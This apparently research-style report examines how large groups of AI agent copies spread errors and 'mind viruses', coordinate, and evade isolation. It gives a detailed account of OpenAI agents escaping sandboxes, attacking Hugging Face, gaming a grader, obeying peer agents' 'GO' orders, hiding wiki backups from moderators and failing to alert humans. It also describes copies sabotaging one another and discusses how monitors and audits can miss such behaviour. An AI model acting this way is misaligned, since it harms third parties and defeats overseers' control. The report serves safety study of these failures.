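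Communication might help here. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two nations whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. Each side gets a payoff of 6 if both systems wait for human approval and 3 if both act, but a system that waits while the other acts gets only 2. Waiting is best for each system if it expects the other to wait, so a trustworthy message might be enough to stop both from acting. A ban on all messages would block that message too.

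### Making the same mistake everywhere

Agents can make correlated errors without exchanging messages or sharing a plan. Anthropic gave a group of agents a job queue with limited capacity and no way to coordinate. The agents flooded the queue with programs that checked for an opening 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Each agent's choice might have been reasonable if the others had not made the same one.

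The same tendency can also break up cooperation, so copies that think alike may abandon a conspiracy as quickly as they form it. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a cooperative partner, the agents could talk, but they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, which ruined their scores.

Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group can turn dangerous suddenly even if no copy has a lasting hidden goal. Something in a shared environment, such as a file in a company's main code store, might cause every copy that reads it to misbehave. Anderson considers this less dangerous than coordinated scheming but thinks developers underestimate it. Adding copies increases the damage from this kind of correlated error without making a warning much more likely. Cutting the messages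 between copies doesn't remove the cause, but a cap on copies limits how many can act on the error before anyone notices.

When copies do interact, a larger group can turn a slight shared leaning into a near-certain outcome. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. They gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't, and each remembers only its last five encounters. The whole group almost always ends up agreeing on a word, even though nobody asks it to.

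All the agents in a group were copies of one of four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 or QwQ-32B. To study very large groups, Flint and colleagues first recorded how likely each model was to choose each word in every possible state of memory. They then simulated the agents from those records, which is much cheaper than running the models. A single GPT-4o agent had no initial preference between the words "White" and "African", but groups came to favour "African":

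| GPT-4o agents in the group | Chance that the group settles on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% |

A few lucky matches at the start can decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large group the luck averages out and the outcome depends on how the model responds to its memory of earlier encounters. Above a critical size, every group that agrees at all agrees on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words.

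Group size can reverse a preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". So a developer can't always predict a group's choice by testing one copy.

The game measures bias, not collusion, and it rewards agents for agreeing. A research group may have no such reward, and its members may have strong evidence for one answer. But copies that share a codebase often benefit from following the same conventions, and a convention about which results to trust or which warnings to ignore could affect safety. If such conventions behave like the words in the game, a developer who tests groups of 20 and then raises the cap to 2,000 could find that the larger group reliably adopts a habit that was rare or absent in the tests.

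## How do errors and goals spread through a group, and does separating it help?

A false belief or an unwanted goal can start in one copy and reach others through messages. The models that epidemiologists use for diseases also describe this kind of spread. Suppose each copy that adopts an idea mentions it to *k* others, chosen at random, and each of them adopts it with probability *p*. While the idea is still rare, one adopter produces on average this many new ones:

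*R* = *kp*

If *R* is below 1, each wave of adopters is smaller than the last and the idea dies out. If *R* is above 1, the idea usually spreads until most mentions reach copies that already have it. Let *z* be the share of the group that has adopted it by then. The adopters have made enough convincing mentions for each copy in the group to receive *Rz* of them on average. Because contacts are random, some copies receive several and others none, and the chance of receiving none is *e*^(−*Rz*). All the other copies adopt the idea, so

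*z* = 1 − *e*^(−*Rz*)

With 10 contacts per copy and a 0.2 chance of adoption, *R* is 2 and the idea reaches about 80% of the group. With 5 contacts, *R* is 1 and the only solution is *z* = 0. By chance, an idea might still reach a few hundred copies out of 10,000, but it won't spread to most of the group.

| Contacts per copy | *R* | Share of a large group that adopts the idea |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 1 or less | Almost none |
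| 6 | 1.2 | 31% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 64% |
| 10 | 2 | 80% |
| 20 | 4 | 98% |

Cutting the contacts from 20 to 10 therefore protects less than a fifth of the group, but cutting them to 5 protects nearly all of it.

The number of copies doesn't appear in *R*. A copy cap limits how many copies can adopt a bad idea, while a limit on contacts can prevent the idea from spreading. The contact limit may have to be very tight. Each agent in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run sent about 270 messages. If every message had gone to a different agent, an idea included in all of them could have spread by convincing only one recipient in 200.

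The model leaves out errors that copies share without exchanging any messages, for example because they all read the same misleading file.

### Ideas designed to spread

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured how often one agent converts another to a mind virus, by which they mean an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. To create mind viruses, they had a language model rewrite a set of instructions over many generations and kept the versions that spread best.

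In the first setting, six coding agents shared a computer and a list of tasks. One agent had the virus in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads first. That agent could only send private messages. After each agent had taken 30 turns, a judge model read every agent's memory file. It counted an agent as infected only if the file clearly argued for the idea.

Concern for the welfare of AI systems spread among agents running nearly every model. A call for AI to dominate people spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Some Gemini agents dropped their coding work, wrote scripts to preserve the message and discussed "purging" agents that hadn't joined. Truly harmful actions were rare. In one trial out of 20, an agent tried to contact the cloud system that hosted the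 sandbox.

The second setting tested whether an idea could survive being passed on many times. Two agents met and exchanged messages, then lost everything except their files. Each newly infected agent later met a fresh one, in chains of up to ten meetings. Some of the viruses included instructions to take an action, such as advertising a cryptocurrency or deleting a user's files.

For these action viruses, the first agent converted its partner in 61% of meetings. Among later agents, 88% had copied the virus into a file that the software loads into the system prompt, and these agents converted their partners in 55% of meetings. Those that had saved it in an ordinary file succeeded in only 17%, mostly because they never mentioned it to the next agent. The two groups' combined success rate is about 50%, so the virus would keep spreading if each agent met more than two others. If every agent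 had used an ordinary file, each would have had to meet about six others for the virus to keep spreading.

A developer might therefore greatly slow the spread of an idea by stopping copies from editing their own standing instructions, without blocking any messages. However, the agents chose where to save the virus, and those that used an ordinary file may have been less convinced to begin with.

A short system-prompt warning about self-spreading ideas worked even better. It stopped the action viruses almost completely, including versions that Papadopoulos and colleagues evolved to get past it. Some warned agents even persuaded infected ones to delete the virus. In the epidemic model, making a share *m* of copies immune lowers *R* to *R*(1 − *m*), so when *R* is 2, warning half the group would be enough to keep an outbreak from growing.

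It's less clear that a warning would stop an ordinary research error, which contains no instruction to copy it. Reminders can also backfire. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that models became more anti-social after playing competitive games with one another, and that repeating their system prompt often made this worse.

The ideas also changed as they spread. One virus that promoted American dominance ended up as a message about the agents' dependence on Linux computers. The infection rate held steady while the original goal faded. This drift may make a harmful goal less dangerous, but an auditor who searches for the original wording could miss later versions.

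Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but limited for now. They designed the viruses themselves, and most of the agents had little else to do. Agents with coding tasks spread the action viruses less, mainly because they got distracted and forgot to pass them on. The same methods failed to produce a successful virus for a simulated social network. A search of Moltbook, a real network for AI agents, found several attempted viruses but none that was very successful. Still, a behaviour may spread without such careful design. Anderson notes that some of the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue.

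### Biases that don't show in the messages

Copies can also influence each other through messages that look harmless. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) arranged six copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B in a chain, each sending a message to the next. They told the first copy to love a certain three-digit number. Some numbers have a hidden association with an animal in this model, so a copy told to love 613 becomes more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal.

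They then asked every copy for its favourite animal, after removing the few conversations that mentioned the animal in question. To check that the number mattered, they repeated the test with random numbers. Compared with a random number, the best number for "lion" made the first copy 66 times as likely to choose a lion, and the last copy six times as likely. But at the end of the chain, the effect was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals.

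An effect on honesty would matter more for safety, but the measured effect was small. In a chain of three copies, Weckbecker and colleagues compared numbers that made the first copy more truthful with numbers that made it less truthful. Scores on questions about common misconceptions differed between the best and worst numbers by 1.8 percentage points for the first copy and 1.3 for the last. By comparison, an explicit instruction to misbehave lowered the score by about 15 points.

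An auditor would have trouble catching this kind of influence, because the messages contain nothing suspicious. A form with fixed fields might not stop it either, since experimental results are full of numbers. But the hidden associations differ between models, so a number that biases one model may have no effect on another. A group of identical copies is the most exposed, which is another reason to include a different model in the group. Nobody has shown, though, that such a faint bias could transmit a complex goal.

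### Which links to cut

Splitting 10,000 copies into 100 groups of 100 cuts the number of links between them from about 50 million to

100 × (100 × 99)/2 = 495,000

or about a hundredth as many. But each copy can still reach 99 others. With a 0.2 chance of adoption, *R* would be about 20 if it mentioned an idea to all of them. The split does little to slow an idea within a group, but it stops the idea from leaving.

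How much this helps depends on how many copies have the idea in the first place. Suppose *R* is 2 and some copies come up with a bad idea on their own:

| Copies that start with the idea | Adopters in one group of 10,000 | Adopters in 100 separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 8,000 | About 650 |
| 1 in 100 | About 8,000 | About 4,500 |
| 1 in 20 | About 8,100 | About 8,000 |

Separating copies into groups works well against a rare accident, such as one copy reading a poisoned web page. It does almost nothing against an idea that occurs to one copy in 20, because nearly every group will contain a copy that has it. Since copies of one model tend to think alike, some of their mistakes will be this common.

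A coordinator can reconnect the groups by exchanging messages with one copy in each, so a discovery can reach every group through only 100 links. The coordinator can also correct a mistake or block it from spreading. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested a similar bottleneck by letting the infected coding agent contact only one other agent, which could contact the rest. Few agents became infected, but the viruses had evolved in a fully connected group and might have adapted to the bottleneck given more time.

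The coordinator may adopt the idea itself and spread it widely. If it messages all 10,000 copies once and each has a 0.2 chance of adopting the idea, about 2,000 will adopt it. Weckbecker and colleagues expect networks with a central hub to be especially vulnerable to hidden biases, though they tested only chains. If the coordinator crashes or the developer has to stop it, all the work that depends on it is also delayed. It therefore makes sense to give this role to the copy that is hardest to mislead, or to a different model.

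The network shape that spreads an idea best also depends on how convincing the idea is. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman (2025) reviews research on ideas that people accept only after hearing them from at least two sources. These ideas can't spread from a single hub, because everyone else hears only from the hub. They spread best in tight clusters, where a person's contacts also know each other. Small groups of copies in constant discussion could therefore convince themselves of something that no copy would believe from a single message.

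### When less communication finds better answers

Sharing accurate results can also lead a group to the wrong answer. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) gives an example with four medical researchers and a new treatment that is in fact better than the old one. They initially put the probability that it is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the last two believe in it enough to test it, and both get discouraging results by bad luck.

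Each of these results has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, each result therefore multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. The most optimistic researcher starts with odds of about 1.94 to 1. After hearing both results, she has odds of 0.86 to 1, a probability of 0.46, so she gives up on the treatment. The other three are even more doubtful, so nobody tests the treatment again and the mistake goes undiscovered.

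If she had seen only her own result, her probability would have been 0.56 and she would have continued. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. AI copies could abandon a promising alignment method in the same way if its first trials go badly and every copy reads the same results board.

Zollman then simulated larger groups with three kinds of network: a ring in which each researcher saw the results of two neighbours, the same ring with a central member connected to everyone, and a network in which everyone saw all the results. The ring found the better treatment most often. The fully connected group found it least often but was much faster. Zollman also tested every possible network of up to six researchers. Networks with fewer links tended to be more reliable, because a run of bad results discouraged only part of the group.

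Lazer and Friedman's *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise* found the same trade-off in simulations of a different kind of problem. Agents searched for the best of many possible solutions, and less successful agents copied more successful ones. On complex problems, groups that shared information quickly did better at first but worse in the long run, because everyone soon copied the same decent solution and stopped looking for a better one.

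An experiment with people produced the opposite result. In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts ran 256 online trials, across eight different networks, in which groups of 16 people worked on a complex problem. Groups did better on the networks that spread information quickly. In other experiments, slower networks did better. In the data-science competitions described in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, the groups with slower networks found better solutions in every trial.

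The difference may come from how members use their connections. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, simulated groups of 16 agents with different skills. An agent could copy its most successful neighbour's solution, or it could collaborate by asking its neighbours how to improve its own. When agents only copied, groups connected in a line, with each agent linked only to its immediate neighbours, did better than fully connected groups. The fully connected groups did better when agents always collaborated.

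Groups that only copied also found worse solutions than the same agents working separately. Collaboration helped because neighbours had different skills and noticed different improvements. Copies of one model have the same skills, so they may have less to offer each other. A developer could encourage collaboration by letting copies ask for comments on their work before they can see the leading solution.

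The benefit of fewer links also depends on the problem. *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?* reports that Zollman's result disappears under other assumptions, and its preprint called reducing connections "a robustly poor recommendation". In the later review, Zollman accepts that a variety of approaches helps mainly with hard problems, because people can usually solve easy ones without it. Alignment research has plenty of hard problems, so this criticism weakens the case for fewer links there but doesn't eliminate it.

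*Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) reports an experiment with groups of 16 people in which tight clustering led members to gather more varied facts but propose less varied theories. This suggests a more selective approach, in which a developer could let copies share a library of experiments freely but have them propose explanations separately.

Tests with AI copies seldom vary only the network, but the sycophancy experiment also suggested that sharing results can make copies converge too soon. Being able to talk doesn't always stop copies from converging or repeating one another's mistakes. When Anthropic told a group of agents to each build something impressive, more than half chose one of two projects: a program that simulates light or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

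### Facts that only one copy knows

Anthropic tested this more directly with a method from psychology called a hidden profile. Four copies had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, but individual copies also knew other facts that should have settled the choice in favour of the right one. After a discussion, each copy voted.

Groups running Mythos 5 chose the right option in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups running the other models did so in between 17% and 36%, which is worse than tossing a coin. A single copy with all the facts was right almost every time, so the groups failed because they shared information poorly, not because the choice was hard. Anthropic compares this with research on people, who tend to discuss what everyone already knows. They either never mention what only they know or drop it once the others seem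 to agree.

This could do harm in alignment research, where only one copy may have seen a model behave strangely. Isolating the copies wouldn't help, because the others would never hear what that copy saw. It may be better to require every copy to file its raw findings, then have one copy read them all before it hears any other copy's conclusion. That works only while the findings fit in one copy's context.

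Copies also need to detect false reports. In another of Anthropic's tests, a copy made decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the copy could detect this only by noticing contradictions. As that rate increased, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

It is hard to fix both weaknesses at once, because a copy that trusts its peers less will accept fewer lies but may also ignore the one peer with the crucial fact. A general instruction to distrust other copies could slow a mind virus but also make the group worse at research.

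### Copies that sabotage each other

Separate copies can also come into conflict if they share equipment. In an experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of the same model control of a server running a Python program, and told each copy to rewrite the program in a different language. The instructions didn't mention the other copies. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs per model.

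The copies soon noticed that something kept undoing their work and assumed it was deliberate. They locked one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and disguised malicious code as another copy's work. They did this even though nobody had given them a hostile goal. Each was trying to follow its own instructions and didn't know that the others had equally legitimate ones.

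The outcome depended heavily on the model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one copy locking out the others or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some of them one copy first won by force and then gave up its advantage. In many of the peaceful runs, the copies left apologies and proposals in the shared code and files, removed their malicious programs and asked a person to decide. Blocking these notes to prevent collusion would have removed the copies' means of ending the conflict.

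Giving each copy its own server would have prevented the fight without any messages. When copies must share a server, a developer can tell each one who else is using it and what those others are trying to do, and then check for conflicting instructions before the work starts.

A truce between copies isn't always what their users want, either. In several Mythos 5 runs, the copies agreed to hold a performance contest between their assigned programming languages. The copy assigned to Rust, a language known for speed, looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing copies accepted the result and abandoned their own users' instructions, though nobody had authorized the copies to decide which user's instructions to follow.

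## What happened when copies meant to be isolated found each other?

The copies in Anthropic's server experiment fought because they shared a machine without knowing about one another. In the summer of 2026, far more OpenAI agents shared a system in the same way, but they cooperated. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone on a test of hacking skill. About 1,200 of them ended up on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that no person had asked for.

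There are two main accounts of what happened. One is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published with a longer technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

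### How the message board began

OpenAI ran most of its training and evaluation with each agent in a separate sandbox. But many of the sandboxes relied on the same internal service, and an agent could leave text there for others to read. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note asking whether anyone else had it. By the next day, other agents had found notes like this and were writing their own.

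Some improvised channels began without any attempt to communicate. OpenAI found cases in training where one agent saved notes for its own use or tested whether it could write to a system, and another agent came across the text and inferred that it wasn't alone.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first note for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the board and reaching the internet without permission |
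| 27 June | Security staff trace an alert to agents using the board but let the evaluation continue |
| 4–6 July | Heavy traffic from agents makes the service fail, and OpenAI wipes the board by rebuilding it |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents set up new boards |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts the agents out |
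| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices unusual activity, stops the evaluation and connects its agents to the attack |

The evaluation behind the attack was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to break into a program using one particular flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it. Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, according to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released to the public.

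The share of agents that misbehaved depends on which ones we count. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000, at most 6% used the board and at most 3.5% joined the attack. But among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% joined, though some may have taken part only briefly.

Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how likely a typical copy would be to join an attack if invited. The agents on the board were those most willing to break rules, and being there may have made them more willing.

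### Why the agents looked for help

OpenAI names four causes: tasks that seemed impossible, cheating to earn a higher score, habits from training in groups, and goals that agents adopted from one another.

No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other task:

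(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47

Many of these tasks probably had no solution. ExploitGym estimates that in 30% to 40% of its tasks, the specified flaw isn't enough to break into the program. But OpenAI's agents rarely gave up, and turned to riskier methods as they ran out of legitimate ones.

Agents that reasoned more were also more likely to join the board. This is a drawback of replacing many copies with a few that work for longer, which otherwise looks like an easy way to comply with a copy cap. The pattern is also a concern for alignment research, where nobody knows in advance which problems can be solved. A developer who gives isolated copies very hard problems and large budgets recreates two of the conditions that led to this incident.

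The second cause, cheating for a higher score, is known as reward hacking. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to get the required answers without doing the tasks, and they could have passed by submitting those answers. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the grader would also check how they got the answers. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

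Newcomers picked up this mistake from the board. When a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder, the founder told it that a correct answer wouldn't be enough. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to deceive a check that didn't exist. Many attacked Hugging Face because they hoped to find information about the grader there. Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned this aim, and 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group.

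The third cause is a side effect of useful training. OpenAI trains its models to hand work to helper agents and exchange information with them through an official tool. It believes this habit carried over to agents without the tool. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

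OpenAI reports no comparison with a similar model trained only to work alone, so this explanation remains a plausible guess. If it is right, training a model to work in groups may make its copies harder to isolate, and a developer can't simply switch teamwork off when the copies need to work alone.

The last cause is that agents took instructions from each other too readily. One agent stopped before running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, because its task didn't cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorization and carried on.

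### What communication added

Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. One reason is that its members could sacrifice their own tasks to help the others. An agent's session ended when it submitted its answer, so an agent working alone could learn nothing from what happened next. In the group, an agent running out of budget could try something that would probably ruin its own task, and the others could learn from the result through the board.

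Some agents recruited volunteers for these experiments. One volunteer tried to delay for two hours, but another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that it had little left to lose and that the result could save "hundreds". The volunteer's reasoning suggests that it gave in, though Wijk and colleagues couldn't confirm that it went ahead.

The group could also continue a project after an agent's session ended. The board's founder passed its notes to the newcomer with the same task. The newcomer had a much larger budget and became the main coordinator. It sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Wijk and colleagues chose 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to it.

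Sharing also let the group change direction quickly. After one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face and another confirmed it, hundreds of agents dropped their other projects and joined the attack within hours.

But nobody knows how much the board helped overall. The agents never achieved their main aim, a general way to fool the grader. Wijk and colleagues say that without further experiments, it is hard to tell how difficult the milestones were or how often coordination distracted the agents instead of helping them. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and warn that the model may have made the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was.

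An agent working alone couldn't have run some of these experiments, which is the best evidence that communication mattered. There is weaker evidence that it made the attack itself much more powerful, because there was no comparison group of agents that stayed isolated. In Anthropic's search for software flaws, there was little difference per token between agents that talked and agents that didn't, at least in the core code. Anderson argues that a real attack gains more from coordination than a search like this does. Attackers who work in parallel can do more before anyone responds, and what one learns about a system may help another break into a different part of it.

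The group also wasted a lot of effort. Agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another volunteered for an experiment that crashed its own session. One agent mistakenly posted under another's name, which set off an action nobody wanted.

Over the four days that Wijk and colleagues studied, the agents found ways to fix some of these problems. When the main list of messages grew too long, at least two agents separately thought of personal mailboxes. Nobody used the first one, but the idea later caught on. After the mix-up over names, agents started signing messages cryptographically to prove who had written them. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages, although at least one agent trusted a signature without checking it. Because a group's organization can improve while it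 runs, a short test may underestimate what the same number of copies could do in a week.

### The agents that refused

Some agents read the board and left. One called the activity "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. Others objected to particular steps. When an agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea on the grounds that it would manipulate a real person, and the first complied. According to OpenAI, some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

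These objections rarely limited the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. The agent that vetoed the email had found the first working Hugging Face credentials.

Wijk and colleagues also found no agent that tried to warn a person in about 1,300 transcripts, and between three and six that considered it. If 1,200 agents had each had an independent 1% chance of reporting, the probability that none would report was about 1 in 170,000. Either the chance was far lower than 1%, or the agents stayed silent for shared reasons.

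Judging by their reasoning, a few thought that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it because no user was present. Some took their concerns to the message board instead. A developer who isolates copies should therefore give each one an obvious way to reach a person. This may not be enough, since the agents that Zarov and colleagues tested had an inspector to report to and still rarely did.

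### What this means for limits on copies

OpenAI had planned for each agent to work in isolation, but about 1,200 agents on one board make about 720,000 possible pairs. The shared service determined the real size of the group, so a developer who wants to cap group size has to count all the copies that can write to the same system.

Splitting up the shared system could make accidental groups smaller. Suppose OpenAI had launched 20,000 agents and given each set of 100 its own service. If 6% had looked for other agents, a typical group would have had about six members. This assumes that the agents couldn't meet anywhere else, but they could reach the internet, and some exchanged files through outside services.

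Isolating agents that ran at different times would also have required separate storage. Agents that started on 10 and 11 July joined the board that earlier agents had built on 8 July. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material left from the earlier activity and used it to regain high-level access to OpenAI's service. A limit on how many agents run at once would not have prevented this.

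Wiping the board didn't stop the agents from communicating either. OpenAI restarted its evaluations on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again the next day by a different method. The research model had trained while the earlier board existed, so wiping it didn't remove any habits the model had learned. However, this was a weak test of whether a deliberate effort could stop the communication, because the staff who led the response didn't know how important the board was and were trying only to repair a security problem.

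Anderson argues, more speculatively, that if developers keep clearing boards without addressing why agents build them, the groups that survive will tend to be more persistent and better hidden.

An accident also gives some evidence about shrinking a group. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues' analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Nobody outside OpenAI has explained why. Activity fell sharply, but according to OpenAI's timeline, agents were still copying private code from Hugging Face on 13 July, helped by access the group had gained earlier. A cap imposed after a large group has made its discoveries may therefore do much less than one in place from the start.

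OpenAI also had several chances to intervene sooner. One team saw the board in late May, and security staff saw it again on 27 June, when the on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. But the leaders who handled the July outage didn't understand what the agents were doing.

A developer that responds slowly also has to set a tighter cap on copies. OpenAI stopped the evaluation about 11 days, or 264 hours, after the founding of the main new board. To allow no more attempts than with a one-hour response, it would have had to run 1/264 as many agents, which would cut a run of 20,000 to about 76. Responding faster would limit research much less than running so few agents, and OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

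### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first shut down the research model, locked away its weights and removed the shared service from the research environment. It then started to rebuild its isolation in layers. High-risk code now has to run in a virtual machine behind two separate sets of network controls, so that a failure in one set doesn't open a way out. OpenAI bars these workloads from the live internet, though some are allowed to use a service that stores copies of web pages. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes share. This change most directly addresses how the agents met.

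These measures may still miss something, because OpenAI had tested the old sandbox too, and the agents escaped by combining flaws nobody knew about. The company now plans to have its own models attack the new barriers continuously. It is also working on clearer rules about who can stop a run, and it expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

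OpenAI is extending its use of training graders that reward a model for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Other exercises teach models to distrust unauthorized instructions and to stay within their original task even when other agents are persuasive. These changes match the causes well, but the graders will be hard to apply to research because they often can't distinguish an impossible problem from one the agent gave up on too soon.

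OpenAI also found that a simpler safeguard could have helped. In a test it created after the incident, agents were more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. If the number of attackers had fallen by the same factor, about seven agents would have joined instead of 700. This estimate is rough because the test didn't measure how a group would have influenced the agents. But the result suggests that OpenAI took a large and avoidable risk by running so many agents without its normal safeguards.

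In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release and, in late August, was still holding back its largest planned training run. A developer who shares services to save money or time should weigh that saving against the money and time lost in a stoppage like this one.

### Meeting places outside the developer's systems

OpenAI's agents had also been meeting on a public website. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes 18,000 messages that the agents posted on a German wiki over six weeks, under 3,700 names they had chosen. The agents shared test answers and ways around their restrictions. The number of agents is uncertain, since one agent could have used several names.

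People did try to remove the agents' messages. According to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, the agents noticed on 19 June that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". Apart from a short burst of edits in early July, activity stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI shut the agents down.

OpenAI didn't tell the public about the wiki for weeks, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. After outside researchers revealed it, the company said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such incidents and promised to propose one, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

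Volunteers then searched for more meeting places. By 10 September they had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of the finds were small, much of the activity was unconfirmed, and the volunteers couldn't link most of the sites to a company, so the search doesn't show that large hidden groups are common. But if copies can write to the public internet, their developer may not know how large a group they belong to.

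Copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 did something similar in cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute. They used public code repositories to coordinate with copies in other test runs, and used accounts that other agents had created. Anderson considers this less serious than OpenAI's case but notes that it involved a different company's model. Anthropic probably also trains its models to work with helper agents, though it hasn't confirmed this. If that training is the cause, other developers who train models for teamwork should expect copies of their models to try to contact each other too.

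## What can auditing the messages catch, and what does it cost?

OpenAI's agents planned the attack on Hugging Face in written messages on a server that OpenAI ran, so anyone who had read and understood the early ones could have raised the alarm before the break-in. A developer that wants to audit messages must decide whether to read them before or after delivery, and whether to read all of them or a sample. It must also decide whether people or models will read them, and whether to judge each message alone or alongside what the rest of the group is doing.

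### Before or after delivery

An audit before delivery can stop a harmful message, and it may delay the work by less time than the audit takes. Zarov and colleagues explain that in Avalon-M1's system, a message never interrupts a copy, which sees it only when its next turn begins. If a model takes five seconds to check a message and the recipient is busy for a minute, the check causes no delay. A copy that has stopped work to wait for the message does lose the five seconds, and it could lose hours if a person has to approve the message.

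Auditing messages after delivery gives the agents time to act. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. The 10,000 agents in its Navier–Stokes run sent 2.7 million messages in 88 hours. At that rate, they would send about 31,000 more messages during that hour of notification and review.

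The delay is longer if the audit waits for an agent to finish. LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026) reports that an earlier OpenAI monitor reviewed coding sessions within 30 minutes after they ended. That works for short sessions, but an agent that runs for four days could send its first suspicious message days before the review.

A developer can also let messages through and hold only risky actions for review. OpenAI's Codex has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model checks any action that needs special permission, then blocks it or asks the user. In preliminary tests on records of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that this mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The copies could still persuade one another of a bad plan, but the second model would check any step that needed special permission.

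### All the messages or a sample

At ten seconds per message, people would need 7,500 hours to read the Navier–Stokes messages, so 85 of them would have to be reading at every moment of the run. A sample is much cheaper, but it can easily miss something rare. If a developer reads a random share *s* of the messages and *h* of them are harmful, the chance that the sample includes at least one harmful message is

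1 − (1 − *s*)ʰ

| Share of messages read | Reading time | Chance of including one of 100 harmful messages | Chance of including one of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.5 hours | 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 75 hours | 63% | 10% |
| 10% | 750 hours | Nearly 100% | 65% |
| All | 7,500 hours | 100% | 100% |

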